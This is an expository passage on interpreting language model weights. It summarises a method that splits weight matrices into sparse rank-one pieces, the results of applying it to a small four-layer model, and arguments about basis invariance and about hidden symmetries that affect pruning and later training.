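Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, want to know how a network computes its outputs, and look for the answer in the weights themselves. Their method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which is a column vector times a row vector. The pieces, alone or in groups, should meet four criteria:

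1. Together they add up to the network's weights.
2. As few as possible matter for any one input.
3. The pieces that matter are sufficient, so removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output nearly the same.
4. Each is as simple as possible.

To enforce the third criterion, VPD searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The resulting pieces in its attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head is not always the right unit of analysis. One query piece was active on some forms of linking verbs such as "is", and together with a particular key piece it detected "it" followed by such a verb. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The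 model is tiny by current standards. They acknowledge that calling such pieces the true mechanisms assumes that realistic networks have true mechanisms.

The search for mechanisms does not have to depend on the basis inside a head, so the two approaches are compatible under changes of that basis. Replacing W_Q by W_QS turns each rank-one piece of W_Q into a rank-one piece of W_QS, and removing either piece has the same effect on the output. A decomposition that is sparse and robust to removals for one set of weights therefore has an equally good counterpart for the other, although a numerical search might not find it.

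Hidden symmetries preserve a network's function but can change the effect of removing a neuron. At (1, 1), removing the first neuron lowers the output of network C from 2 to 1 but leaves the output of network C′ at 2. Measuring the effect of a removal gave stable rankings in all of Kim's tests, but the tests of attention heads used only rescaling, which does not change what a head contributes.

This difference is irrelevant to what C and C′ compute, but it determines what will happen when someone prunes or edits them. In *Architecture Before the Formula*, Rosario Freytes (2026) argues more generally that no single notion of equivalence suits every scientific question. The role of an operation depends on what produces its inputs and what uses its outputs, and its own input-output function specifies neither. Rosario Freytes also shows that networks that are equivalent now may not stay equivalent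 after further training, so predicting how a network will learn can require information that its current function does not contain.
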